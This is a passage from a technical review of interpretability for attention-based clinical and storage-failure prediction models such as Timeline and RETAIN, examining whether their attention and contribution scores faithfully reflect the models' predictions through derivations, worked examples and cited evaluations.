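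The third device had the same type of alarm on days 2 and 5, with scores of only 0.05 and 0.06. Giurgiu and Schumann take this as a sign that the model is sensitive to when an alarm occurs. However, the two devices differ in other ways. For instance, the failing device had slow-write alarms in the same window as the peak write-time alarms, and the healthy one didn't. Isolating the effect of timing would require moving an alarm within a single log and changing nothing else.

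### The hospital results

The source data for Timeline covers 161,366 patients with breast cancer. Bai and colleagues made two datasets from it, one with only hospital stays (45,104 patients) and one with all types of visits (93,123 patients). The task was to predict which of 18 groups the main diagnosis at the next hospital stay would belong to.

| Model | Accuracy, hospital stays only | Accuracy, all visits |
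|---|---|---|
| Always the most common group | 0.212 | 0.245 |
| Plain bidirectional LSTM | 0.298 | 0.516 |
| Dipole | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Timeline | 0.315 | 0.530 |

Dipole, an earlier model with attention weights for whole visits, was the best baseline. Bai and colleagues tested on a tenth of the data, so Timeline's lead over Dipole for hospital stays was about 54 patients out of 4,500.

The comparison with the plain bidirectional LSTM is more informative about the scores, because the two models differ only in how they build the window vectors. Timeline was ahead by 1.7 percentage points on one dataset and 1.4 on the other, so attention and decay together seem to give the LSTM a more useful input. But there is no version with only one of the two, so it isn't clear which helped. And an average over thousands of patients can't establish that a particular code's score is right for a particular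 patient. A model could become more accurate because its decay terms filter out old visits, while its attention weights divide up the recent visits in a way that has little to do with the prediction.

Bai and colleagues illustrated individual explanations with two made-up patients who resembled the real ones. Timeline predicted a tumor for one patient with a probability of 0.99, and gave its highest scores to a breast cancer code and a breast symptom. For the other, it predicted a disease of the muscles or bones with a probability of 0.67, and gave its highest score to a bone fracture. A doctor would probably find both explanations sensible, which is evidence of plausibility, as with the storage devices.

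### Moving one diagnosis back in time

Bai and colleagues also ran one experiment that comes closer to testing faithfulness. They made up a patient with two visits. The first had a single code, for breast cancer, and the second had a single code, for high cholesterol, ten days before the prediction. They then varied the date of the cancer visit from 11 to 160 days before the prediction. Timeline confidently predicted a tumor when the cancer visit was less than 60 days old, and a disease of the circulatory system when it was more than 80 days old.

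The experiment changes only one number in the model's input, the cancer code's score. Each visit has one code, so every attention weight is 1 and each code's score equals its decay term. The visits stay in the same order, and the LSTM gets no other information about time. In this case, at least, the whole change in the prediction must therefore come from the falling score.

The same simplicity limits what one can conclude, because an attention weight that is always 1 can't be wrong. The experiment therefore tests the decay term but not the part of the formula that divides a score among several codes.

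It also suggests that the scores aren't on the same scale as the output. The decay term of the cancer code falls a little every day, but the prediction hardly moves for the first seven weeks and then switches within about three weeks. The score of the cholesterol code never changes, because that visit is always ten days old, so it is the same whether the model predicts a tumor or a circulatory disease with high confidence. Someone who saw only this score couldn't tell whether the code had decided the prediction or made no difference.

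Neither paper deletes high-scoring events to see whether the prediction changes, but later papers have done this for related models. *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) blanks out one visit at a time in kidney patients' records and measures the change in the logit, the number that the final $\sigma$ turns into a probability. Removing the visit with the most attention changed the logit by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.08 for the visit with the least. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) also runs erasure tests on a model that forecasts irregular measurements. These results don't apply to Timeline or the storage model, which have different architectures, but they indicate that the check is feasible.

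### Old events start with almost no weight

In both papers the most recent events tend to have the highest scores, and the researchers present this as learned. Bai and colleagues write that Timeline has a "strong preference towards recent visits", but some of that preference was there before training started.

At Timeline's starting values ($\theta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$ per day), the decay term falls from 0.73 on the day of the visit to 0.12 after 30 days and about 0.0001 after 100 days. An untrained Timeline therefore weights a code from today about 6,000 times as heavily as the same code from 100 days ago. In one of the made-up patients, no code from the visits 298 and 185 days before the prediction scored more than 0.0002. The scores for those visits would also have been practically zero before any training.

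Training can change the starting values, but old events produce only small gradients. The slope of the decay term with respect to $\mu$ has magnitude $\Delta\,\delta(1-\delta)$. At the starting values, this is 3.9 for a code that is 20 days old and 0.012 for one that is 100 days old. Even if both were equally useful to the LSTM, the older one would push $\mu$ about 300 times less. Timeline uses the Adam optimizer, which scales up small gradients and may partly offset this. But when a code occurs in both recent and old visits, the recent ones will mostly determine its decay curve.

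Training moved some codes well away from their starting values. The curve for heart failure, for instance, ended up rising with time. In the other made-up patient, the four codes from a visit 153 days before the prediction had scores totaling 2.0, whereas the starting values would have given about 0.0000025. So Timeline can learn a long memory for some diagnoses. But a score of zero for an old code could mean either that the code proved useless in training or that training never moved its values far from where they started.

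Timeline has another source of recency that the scores don't reflect. In Bai and colleagues' equations, the prediction depends on the bidirectional LSTM's output at the last visit. The forward half of that output has processed the whole history, but the backward half has processed only the last visit. The last visit therefore reaches the output through both halves, while each earlier visit reaches it only through the forward half, where the forget gates can weaken its contribution.

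Giurgiu and Schumann don't give the starting values for the storage model, so it is harder to tell how much of the extra weight it gives late alarms is learned. We can work out some of the trained decay terms from their results, because in a window with a single alarm type the score is the frequency times the decay term. For slow reads on the failing device, the decay term is about 0.01 on day 5 and 0.02 on day 9. Timeline's starting values would have given around 0.5 on both days. If the storage model started from the same values, with time in days, then training must have greatly reduced the weight it gives old alarms.

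The second device doesn't fit this curve. Two slow reads on day 6 have a combined score below 0.01 on that device, compared with 0.02 for two slow reads from the evening before on the failing device. With a single decay curve, the later pair couldn't have the lower score. Separate models for May and June could explain the difference.

This doesn't make the low scores of old events unfaithful, because a decay term of 0.0001 keeps an event out of the LSTM whether the term comes from training or from the starting values. But high scores for recent events don't confirm that the explanation works. Giurgiu and Schumann faulted LIME's explanation of a separate classifier for highlighting early spikes. A model whose decay terms shrink with age could hardly give such spikes a high score, so its explanation would seem plausible by that standard regardless of what its LSTM did with the recent alarms.

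### What lies between the score and the output

The analysis in the rest of this section isn't in either paper, but it follows from their equations. Let $\ell$ be the logit. If one holds all the scores fixed and looks at small changes in the window vectors, event $x$ in window $t$ contributes approximately

$$
\varphi_t(x)\,\big(g_t \cdot e_x\big), \qquad g_t = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_t},
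$$

to the logit. The vector $g_t$ is the slope of the logit with respect to each entry of the window vector. The composite score is only the first of the two factors. The second can be large, zero or negative, and no part of the score depends on it.

The second factor includes the length of the embedding, which can outweigh a difference in scores, as the previous section noted. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that vector length matters in BERT, a transformer language model. Earlier researchers had been puzzled by BERT's large attention weights on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors with large weights tended to be short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. The short lengths largely canceled out the large weights, so these tokens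 contributed little.

They also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words by giving them short vectors, and that its attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was. Something similar could happen with alarms. Large read transfers make up 30 percent of the storage alarms, and training might well have shortened their embedding for that reason. An engineer who compared scores would not see this. Multiplying each score by the length of its embedding would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't account for the embedding's direction.

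Direction matters because the LSTM may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, proved a version of this for a text classifier with one layer of attention followed by output weights. Their formulas for this model's gradient and LIME explanations both contain the output weights, which are not part of the attention weights. If the output weights map a word's vector to zero, LIME's score for the word does not depend on its attention weight. However, the gradient formula is proportional to the attention weight, which may be one reason why attention and gradients sometimes agree. Lopardo and colleagues caution that these results may not hold for deeper models, and the event models have an LSTM between the weighted sum and the output.

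The slope $g_t$ also depends on the LSTM's gates and on every later window. A forget gate can erase what the LSTM stored from a window without changing that window's scores.

### Scores without a sign

Attention weights, decay terms and frequencies can't be negative, so the composite score can't be either. An event that lowered the predicted probability of failure would get a positive score, just like one that raised it. This makes the scores especially hard to interpret for the healthy devices. On the second device, a slow read on day 10 has a score of 0.04. The model gave this device a failure probability of 0.23, and the score doesn't show whether the slow read raised or lowered that probability.

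For Timeline the problem is worse, because there are 18 possible outcomes and each code still has only one score. The probabilities of the 18 outcomes always add up to 1, so a code can't make all of them more likely. In the experiment with the cancer visit, a recent cancer code made a tumor more likely and a circulatory disease less likely, but its score would be the same in an explanation of either probability.

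In *Additive Explanations for Anomalies Detected from Multivariate Temporal Data*, Giurgiu and Schumann (2019) used signed scores for a different task, explaining why a network had flagged a stretch of measurements as abnormal. For one storage environment, they found 12 measurements that contributed to the anomaly, most of them about reading, writing and caching. Disk utilization, processor utilization and a queue time counteracted it. They concluded that the problem was with input and output and that the disks and processors weren't overloaded. Unsigned scores could have put all of these measurements in one list of important factors.

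Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, show where the sign comes from in a simpler model. Their classifier multiplies the attention-weighted sum directly by the output weights, so its output is

$$
s = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j, \qquad s_j = h_j \cdot W .
$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector of word $j$, $W$ is the vector of output weights, and $s_j$ is the word's polarity score. The attention weight sets how much the word counts, and the polarity score sets the direction of its effect.

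They also analyzed how training changes the two quantities. Under suitable settings, words that strongly indicate either label should get more attention than neutral words, and they found roughly this in film reviews and newsgroup posts. This is the best reason to expect attention weights to carry some information about importance. If something similar happens in the event models, a high score would suggest that an event matters, but it wouldn't show which label the event indicates.

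However, the result depended on the number by which the model divides its relevance numbers before the softmax. Positive words got more attention than neutral words when this number was 10, and less when it was 100. Accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 82.2 to 81.2 percent. With the larger number, the attention weights were nearly equal, so the output depended mainly on the polarity scores. Timeline uses 10, the square root of its vector length. But Sun and Lu's model has no recurrent network after the weighted sum, so their analysis doesn't establish that Timeline's scores work equally well.

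### A case where the lowest score matters most

The earlier example, in which events A, B and C scored 1.12, 0.68 and 0.20, can show how much the scores may differ from the events' effects on the output. Suppose the LSTM gives zero weight to every coordinate of the window vector except one, on which the embeddings of A, B and C have the values 0, 0.1 and −2. The attention step uses only the other coordinates. With three of these, one for each event type, suitable query and key matrices can produce any table of attention weights, including the one used earlier, so the scores stay the same.

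Each event passes on its score times its value on the coordinate that the LSTM reads:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 1.12 \times 0 = 0\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.68 \times 0.1 = 0.068\\
\text{C:}\quad & 0.20 \times (-2) = -0.40
\end{aligned}
$$

The LSTM receives the sum, −0.332, and almost all of it comes from C, the event with the lowest score. If a higher value on this coordinate means a higher risk of failure, C also lowers the risk.

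To turn this into a probability, let this be the only window, let the LSTM have a single memory cell with gates that stay close to 1, and let the output weight be 5. The equations of the LSTM then reduce to

$$
\hat y = \sigma\big(5 \tanh(\tanh(-0.332))\big) = 0.18 .
$$

With no events, the probability would be 0.50. The last column of the table gives the probability after deleting one event and recomputing the attention weights.

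| Event | Score | Passed on to the LSTM | Failure probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 0 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.59 |

Deleting C more than triples the probability of failure. Deleting B barely changes it, even though B's score is more than three times as high as C's. An engineer who followed the scores would investigate A first and probably never get to C.

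Deleting A reduces the probability from 0.18 to 0.07, even though A passes on nothing. A takes up some attention that would otherwise go to C, which lowers the risk. Without A, C's score rises from 0.20 to 0.36. A's effect on the prediction therefore has nothing to do with its own embedding. Even the product of the score and the slope, which corrects for everything in the previous two subsections, would give A a contribution of zero.

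The example doesn't depend on which scoring rule the network follows. Under the rule that seems to have produced the published storage scores, C would have the highest score and B the lowest. If B then had the value −2 and C the value 0.1, the lowest-scored event would again matter most.

This proves only that such a mismatch is possible. The embeddings and the LSTM are trained together, so the LSTM may well learn to respond to the same events that receive high scores. Sun and Lu's results give some support for this. Kobayashi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it, because BERT's largest attention weights often belong to vectors that contribute little, even though BERT is a trained model. The published scores cannot show whether the storage model or Timeline has this mismatch, because they would look the same either way.

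### When a window passes nothing on

The scores do give one firm guarantee about whole windows. The previous section showed that the scores in a window add up to the sum of frequency times decay. No score can be negative, so if all of those products are zero, every score in the window is zero too. The window vector is then zero, and the events in the window pass nothing on to the LSTM, regardless of the length or direction of their embeddings or what the LSTM would have done with them.

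A sigmoid never quite reaches zero, so in practice one needs a version for small totals. The length of a sum of vectors can't exceed the sum of their lengths, which gives

$$
\lVert w_t \rVert \;\le\; \sum_x \varphi_t(x)\, \lVert e_x \rVert \;\le\; \Big(\sum_n r_n\, \delta(n,\Delta)\Big)\, \max_x \lVert e_x \rVert .
$$

A small total therefore means a short window vector, unless one of the embeddings is very long. Anyone with access to the model can use the length of the longest embedding to compute the limit on the window vector's length.

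For the failing storage device, this makes the scores of 0.00 on the first evening more reliable than the 0.80 on the last one. The first evening had 11 alarms of three types, and all three scores round to zero. The total for the window must be below 0.04, whichever rule the network follows. Unless the embeddings are unusually long, an engineer can conclude that those 11 alarms had almost no influence on the prediction. The 0.80 only means that a sizable multiple of an embedding went into the LSTM.

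The guarantee is that removing the events in a window would not change the prediction, provided the LSTM still performs a step for that window. When the LSTM reads a zero vector, it still performs a step, with gates that depend on its previous hidden state and its biases. Each such step can erase more of the earlier memory, so removing the empty windows from the history could change the prediction.

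A single low score in a window with a substantial total gives no such guarantee. In the example, C had a score of 0.20 and decided the prediction, because its embedding had a large value on the coordinate that mattered. Even a score of zero isn't enough, because the event can still add to the scores of other events. Bai and colleagues write that codes with a weight of 0 "are ignored during the prediction". That fairly describes a visit from 298 days ago in which every code has a score of zero, but not the office consultation that supplied nearly half of the breast cancer code's score.

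## Can the score be carried through to the output?

The composite score goes only as far as the LSTM's input. RETAIN has no recurrent network between an embedding and the output, so Choi and colleagues could carry RETAIN's score through to the output.

### How RETAIN makes a prediction

RETAIN represents visit $j$ by a vector $x_j$ with one entry per code, which is 1 if the code occurs in the visit and 0 if it doesn't. The $k$-th column of the embedding matrix $W_{emb}$ is the embedding of code $k$, so multiplying the two adds up the embeddings of the visit's codes:

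$$
v_j = W_{emb}\, x_j .
$$

Two recurrent networks then read the visit vectors, starting with the most recent visit and working back to the first. One outputs a hidden state $g_j$ for each visit and the other a hidden state $h_j$. RETAIN turns these into the visit weights $\alpha_j$ and the coordinate weights $\beta_j$:

$$
e_j = w_\alpha \cdot g_j + b_\alpha, \qquad
\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_T = \mathrm{softmax}(e_1, \dots, e_T), \qquad
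\beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta).
$$

The entries of $\beta_j$ lie between −1 and 1, so they can shrink a coordinate of the embedding or reverse its sign. The last two steps form a context vector $c$ and the prediction:

$$
c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc + b).
$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of output weights for each class. For a yes-or-no outcome it has a single row, and a sigmoid replaces the softmax.

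Choi and colleagues chose the reverse order partly to imitate doctors, who tend to work from the present into the past. They also chose it because RETAIN can make a new prediction after every visit, and a network that read forwards would give the first visit the same $e_1$ and $\beta_1$ in every prediction. Reading back from the latest visit allows these values to change.

### The contribution coefficient

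Since $v_j$ is a sum of embeddings, one can substitute it into the last step and collect the terms for each code:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Wc + b &= W \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot \Big(\sum_k x_{j,k}\, W_{emb}[:,k]\Big) + b \\
&= \sum_j \sum_k \underbrace{\alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}}_{\omega_{j,k}} + b .
\end{aligned}
$$

The term $\omega_{j,k}$ is the contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$. Choi and colleagues call everything in it except $x_{j,k}$ the contribution coefficient. For a code that either occurs or doesn't, the two are equal. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the contribution is the coefficient multiplied by the measured value.

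Suppose a visit has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = (0.4, 0.5)$, one of its codes has the embedding (1, −2), and the output weights are (2, 1). Multiplying $\beta$ and the embedding entry by entry gives (0.4, −1). The dot product of this with the output weights is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives −0.1. The code therefore lowers the logit by 0.1, as long as the weights stay as they are.

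Unlike a composite score, the contribution coefficient includes the embedding's length and direction, and its sign shows whether the code's term raises or lowers the output. With several classes, each code has a separate coefficient for each class. Because the softmax compares the classes, these coefficients have to be compared too. A code that adds 1 to the softmax input for a tumor and 2 to the input for heart disease contributes positively to both, but makes a tumor less likely relative to heart disease.

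The contributions also add up to $Wc$, which equals the logit (the output before the softmax or sigmoid) minus the bias $b$. For an empty record, every $v_j$ is zero, so the logit is $b$. RETAIN's contributions therefore satisfy completeness with an empty record as the baseline, although they add up to a difference in logits, not probabilities.

In Choi and colleagues' formula, a visit with a large $\alpha_j$ contributes nothing if the contributions of its codes cancel out. The largest $\alpha_j$ therefore don't always identify the visits that contribute most, although Choi and colleagues write that they do. Summing the contributions of a visit's codes gives a better visit score, and later variants of RETAIN use this sum.

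### Predicting heart failure

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital network. The records covered 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 similar patients who didn't, and included their diagnoses, medications and procedures from the preceding 18 months. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed heart failure than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

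| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.7900 |
| Feedforward network on code counts | 0.8256 |
| Two-layer recurrent network | 0.8706 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 |

The difference between RETAIN and the ordinary recurrent network is far smaller than the standard error of about 0.008. Taking the recurrence out of the main path did not measurably reduce accuracy, at least on this task.

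The RETAIN paper illustrates its explanations with one patient from the test set, who had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and finally heart failure. RETAIN gave this patient a risk of 0.2474, about twice the share of heart failure patients in the data. The skin codes contributed little, and the recent heart codes contributed most. A doctor would expect this, so it is evidence that the explanation is plausible.

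When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits in the record, the predicted risk fell to 9.0 percent, a drop of about 1.2 on the logit scale. The codes, their embeddings and the output weights stayed the same, so the whole drop came from $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The order of the visits mattered a great deal to the prediction, but the explanation has no entry for order and can only spread its effect over the contributions of the codes.

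They also added antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, two kinds of medication for an irregular heartbeat, to the original record. The risk fell to 0.2165, and the medications had negative contributions. The contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit also fell, although those diagnoses hadn't changed. The total drop of 0.17 in the logit combines the medications' own contributions with the changes they caused in the contributions of other codes. The medications' scores don't include those changes.

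Choi and colleagues take the lower risk as a sign that proper medication can help the patient, but the experiment shows only how the model responds to medication codes.

### What changes when an event is deleted

The derivation treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as constants, but both depend on the codes in the record. If $\ell$ is the logit, and $\omega'$ is a contribution that RETAIN recomputes after the deletion of one event, then

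$$
\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}} = \omega_{\text{event}} + \sum_{\text{others}} (\omega_{\text{other}} - \omega'_{\text{other}}).
$$

The contribution coefficient gives only the first term. The second can outweigh it, as an invented example with two visits shows. (The working in the rest of this subsection is not in the RETAIN paper, but it follows from the equations above.)

Suppose two visits have single-number embeddings, 1 for the earlier visit and 2 for the later one, and visit weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose also that $\beta$ and $W$ equal 1 and there is no bias. The output before the sigmoid is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, and the first visit contributes +0.2. Deleting the first visit leaves the softmax with only one visit to weight, so the second visit's weight becomes 1 and the output rises to 2.0. The first visit therefore has a positive contribution even though its presence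 lowers the output by 0.2.

| What happens to the first visit | Weight of first visit | Weight of second visit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Its value becomes 0 and the weights stay fixed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Its value becomes 0 and its weight falls to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| It disappears from the record | none | 1 | 2.0 |

The contribution of +0.2 corresponds to the second row. The third row shows what could happen if we replaced the visit with a zero vector but kept its place in the sequence, since the recurrent networks might then give it a different weight. "Removing" an event can therefore mean several things, and the contribution coefficient matches only one of them.

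More generally, let $u_j = W(\beta_j \odot v_j)$ be what visit $j$ would add to the output if its weight were 1, and let $\bar u$ be the weighted average of this quantity over the other visits. If deleting the visit leaves the other visits' $e$ and $\beta$ unchanged, then

$$
\text{contribution} = \alpha_j u_j, \qquad \text{effect of deletion} = \alpha_j (u_j - \bar u).
$$

The contribution compares the visit with zero, while deletion compares it with the rest of the record. The two have opposite signs whenever $u_j$ lies between zero and $\bar u$. This could easily happen for a very sick patient, where a moderately worrying visit would have a positive contribution but take attention away from more worrying ones.

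The condition in that formula holds exactly for the oldest visit, because the networks process the visits from newest to oldest and compute $e$ and $\beta$ for every later visit before they reach it. But deleting the most recent visit can change the weights of every earlier visit, and no simple formula describes those changes.

The reverse order also makes it fairly safe to say that the oldest part of a record has almost no influence on the prediction when its visit weights are tiny, unless its values are extremely large. If that part has a total visit weight of $\varepsilon$, deleting it changes the logit by $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the average $u$ of the old visits and that of the recent ones. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the averages differ by 2, the change is 0.02. A small contribution doesn't justify the same conclusion, because a visit with a large weight and a value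 near zero also contributes little, but deleting it would shift its weight to the other visits.

Treating the weights as fixed is a substantial approximation. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ really were constants, RETAIN would be a linear model, in which each code in each position always had the same effect. One diagnosis can change the meaning of another only through the weights. Choi and colleagues say they deliberately made the prediction depend considerably on the process that generates the weights. The gap between logistic regression's AUC of 0.79 and RETAIN's 0.87 gives a rough idea of how much this helps, although part of that gap may come from the order of the visits, which the code counts leave out.

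### How time enters

The standard version of RETAIN uses the order of the visits but not their dates. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues add a timestamp to each visit vector before it enters the recurrent networks. Using the logarithm of the number of days since the first visit raised the AUC by 0.003, less than half the standard error. The context vector still uses $v_j$ without the timestamp, so time affects a code's contribution only through $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Unlike Timeline, this version has no decay curve for each diagnosis to plot and inspect.

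Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018) made more use of dates in *RetainVis*, a visual tool for exploring patient records. Its model, RetainEX, gives its recurrent networks three versions of the time $\Delta$ since the previous visit: $\Delta$ itself, $1/\Delta$ and $1/\log(e + \Delta)$. The team tested RetainEX on Korean insurance data, predicting heart failure and cataracts from about half a year of visits. For heart failure, the AUC was 0.905 for RETAIN, 0.946 for RetainEX without the time inputs and 0.954 with them. For cataracts, RetainEX had an AUC of 0.975 with or without the time inputs.

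Most of the improvement over RETAIN therefore came from something other than dates. Kwon and colleagues credit the two embeddings they use for each code, one that the recurrent networks use to compute the weights and one that goes into the context vector. But RetainEX also processes the visits in both directions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Both changes make the contributions harder to interpret as effects. The formula for a code's contribution contains only its second embedding, so a code whose second embedding is zero has a contribution of zero, even though its first embedding can still change the weights on every visit. When the networks read in both directions, deleting an old visit can also change the $e$ and $\beta$ of recent ones, so the guarantee about old visits with tiny weights no longer holds.

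RetainVis partly makes up for this by letting users add or remove codes and change the dates of visits, after which RetainEX computes a new prediction. This measures the effect of an edit with all the weights free to change. Users can also ask for a code to contribute more, and the program then adjusts the second embeddings to increase its contribution. In a case study, a fictional analyst edits the record of a heart failure patient whose risk RetainEX had predicted to be only 0.076. The analyst removes some injuries and painkillers, moves visits closer together and asks for larger contributions from high blood pressure and three other codes. The risk rises to 0.600. Since the record and the model both changed, the result doesn't show how much the injuries had lowered the original prediction.

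De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted RETAIN to forecast the blood glucose of people with diabetes 30 minutes ahead. The output is a glucose level, so there is no sigmoid, and the contributions and the bias add up to the forecast. The input is three hours of glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake, in five-minute steps. In two groups of six patients, RETAIN's typical error was 19.5 and 20.3 mg/dL, compared with 19.3 and 19.7 for an LSTM.

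De Bois and colleagues found no benefit from reading the history backwards, so their networks read it forwards. To average contributions over many forecasts, they divide the size of each contribution by the sum of all the sizes. Contributions of 3, −2 and 1 become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Using sizes prevents positive and negative values from canceling out but discards the sign. By this measure, readings more than an hour old contributed almost nothing, and they concluded that the model doesn't use them.

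That conclusion would be safer if the networks processed the readings in reverse order. In forward order, they have already processed two hours of older readings when they compute the weights for the last hour, so the older readings could influence the forecast through those weights even if their own contributions were zero. Reverse order may be unnecessary for accuracy, but it affects what one can infer from a small contribution. Deleting the first two hours and rerunning the model would show whether the forecast depends on them.

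In some successors, the scores no longer add up exactly to the output. Li and Padman's Chain-of-Influence computes a similar product of visit weight, coordinate weights and embedding, but leaves out the output weights, so the product's sign doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered the risk. Because the model also has transformer layers between the weighted embeddings and the output, the products don't add up to anything it predicts.

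### Comparisons with other methods and with clinicians

One could test the contribution coefficient directly by deleting codes from a record, running RETAIN again and comparing each change in the output with the deleted code's contribution. Several studies have done something similar, but not this exact test.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six attribution methods by removing inputs and recording how the predicted probability changed. RETAIN's coefficient wasn't among the six, although RETAIN co-designer Jimeng Sun is a co-author. For models with attention, the most faithful method overall was one that weights attention by its gradients. It beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and each of the other methods in at least five. This supports the general idea of combining an attention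 weight with its effect on the output, as RETAIN does. But the formula and networks differ from RETAIN's, so the result isn't evidence that RETAIN's own scores are faithful.

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, did include RETAIN among the 14 methods they compared. They used the records of two intensive care patients, with a prediction of circulatory failure every five minutes. RETAIN's scores changed smoothly over time but had a narrow range, and the high ones mostly appeared after the failure had begun. Yadav and Subbian count this as a flaw because they wanted early warning signs. However, they judged the scores by looking at heat maps, and a model that responds mainly to a failure already under way should have high scores at that point. They also note that RETAIN was designed for separate hospital visits,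 not a continuous stream of measurements.

Two older studies used artificial data, so the researchers knew which inputs determined the label. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, generated series with three measurements, of which exactly one mattered at any time. RETAIN's average precision in identifying it was 0.42, the lowest of nine methods. Picking at random would give about 0.33. Integrated gradients scored 0.56 and their own method 0.88.

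*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) used an easier task, in which the label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one measurement. It reports the probability that a method scores an input that mattered above one that didn't. This was 0.25 for RETAIN, which is worse than guessing, and at least 0.92 for the seven other methods. On two harder tasks, RETAIN and most of the other methods were close to 0.5.

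They also ran a deletion test on real intensive care records, replacing the 50 highest-scoring observations with the previous measurements. The AUC for predicting death fell by 0.032 with RETAIN's scores and by between 0.056 and 0.133 with the other methods' scores, so the other methods had found observations that mattered more to the prediction.

These results show that RETAIN's contribution scores are a poor guide to what matters in the data, or to what another model uses, but not that they misrepresent RETAIN's own predictions. The coefficient consists of RETAIN's own weights, so it can't explain any other network, but Tonekaboni and colleagues measured the fall in AUC on a separate recurrent network. RETAIN may have relied on different observations from that network. The tests on artificial data have a similar weakness, because a faithful explanation of a model that learned the wrong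 rule would also point to the wrong inputs.

Comparisons with clinicians are even weaker evidence. Kwon and colleagues tested only whether the scores were plausible. They checked the codes with the highest contributions to heart failure against medical knowledge, and found high blood pressure, coronary heart disease and common heart drugs among them. One of the experts they consulted worried that the scores would be one more thing for a doctor to verify. *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives* reports that RETAIN predicted long stays better than a physician did (AUC 0.81 against 0.58), but this compares the predictions, not the explanations.

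Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, observe that evaluations of explanations in this field often stop at plausibility or visualization. They say it is debated whether attention weights are reliable explanations, yet they recommend models like RETAIN for following treatments over time.

Medical researchers already use RETAIN's scores to look for causes of disease. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer, averaged each code's score over visits and then over patients, and ranked the codes as "risk factors" and "protective factors". If these labels come from the sign of the contribution, they can misdescribe even the model. In the example with two visits, the first visit would be labelled a risk factor, although deleting it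 raises the predicted risk.

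## What happens to the prediction when the attention weights are changed?

Deleting an event from a record can change both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. To test the weights alone, one can overwrite them, keep the vectors fixed and see whether the prediction changes. Three pairs of researchers published such experiments in 2019 and disagreed about what the results meant. They worked mainly with text classifiers in which attention comes after a recurrent network, so only some of their findings apply to composite scores, whose attention comes before the LSTM.

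### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also count as important by other measures, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They found that neither was consistently true.

To compare attention with other measures, they trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on film reviews, tweets, news, hospital notes and several question-answering tasks, then ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient, so it leaves out any effect a word has on the output by changing those weights. They also trained averaging models, which compute each word's vector from that word alone and then take an attention-weighted average of the vectors.

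They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradient | Averaging model: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
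| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Hospital notes, type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

The ranges give the averages for the two classes of text. A correlation of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on about 70 percent of word pairs. At 0.10 they agree on 55 percent, barely more than two random rankings would.

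Jain and Wallace interpreted this cautiously. They didn't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they said that how high the correlation should be is a subjective question. They also worried that in long texts, where many words hardly matter, the ranking of those words is mostly noise. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher than the agreement of either with attention. It remained possible that attention gets the top few words right and the rest wrong.

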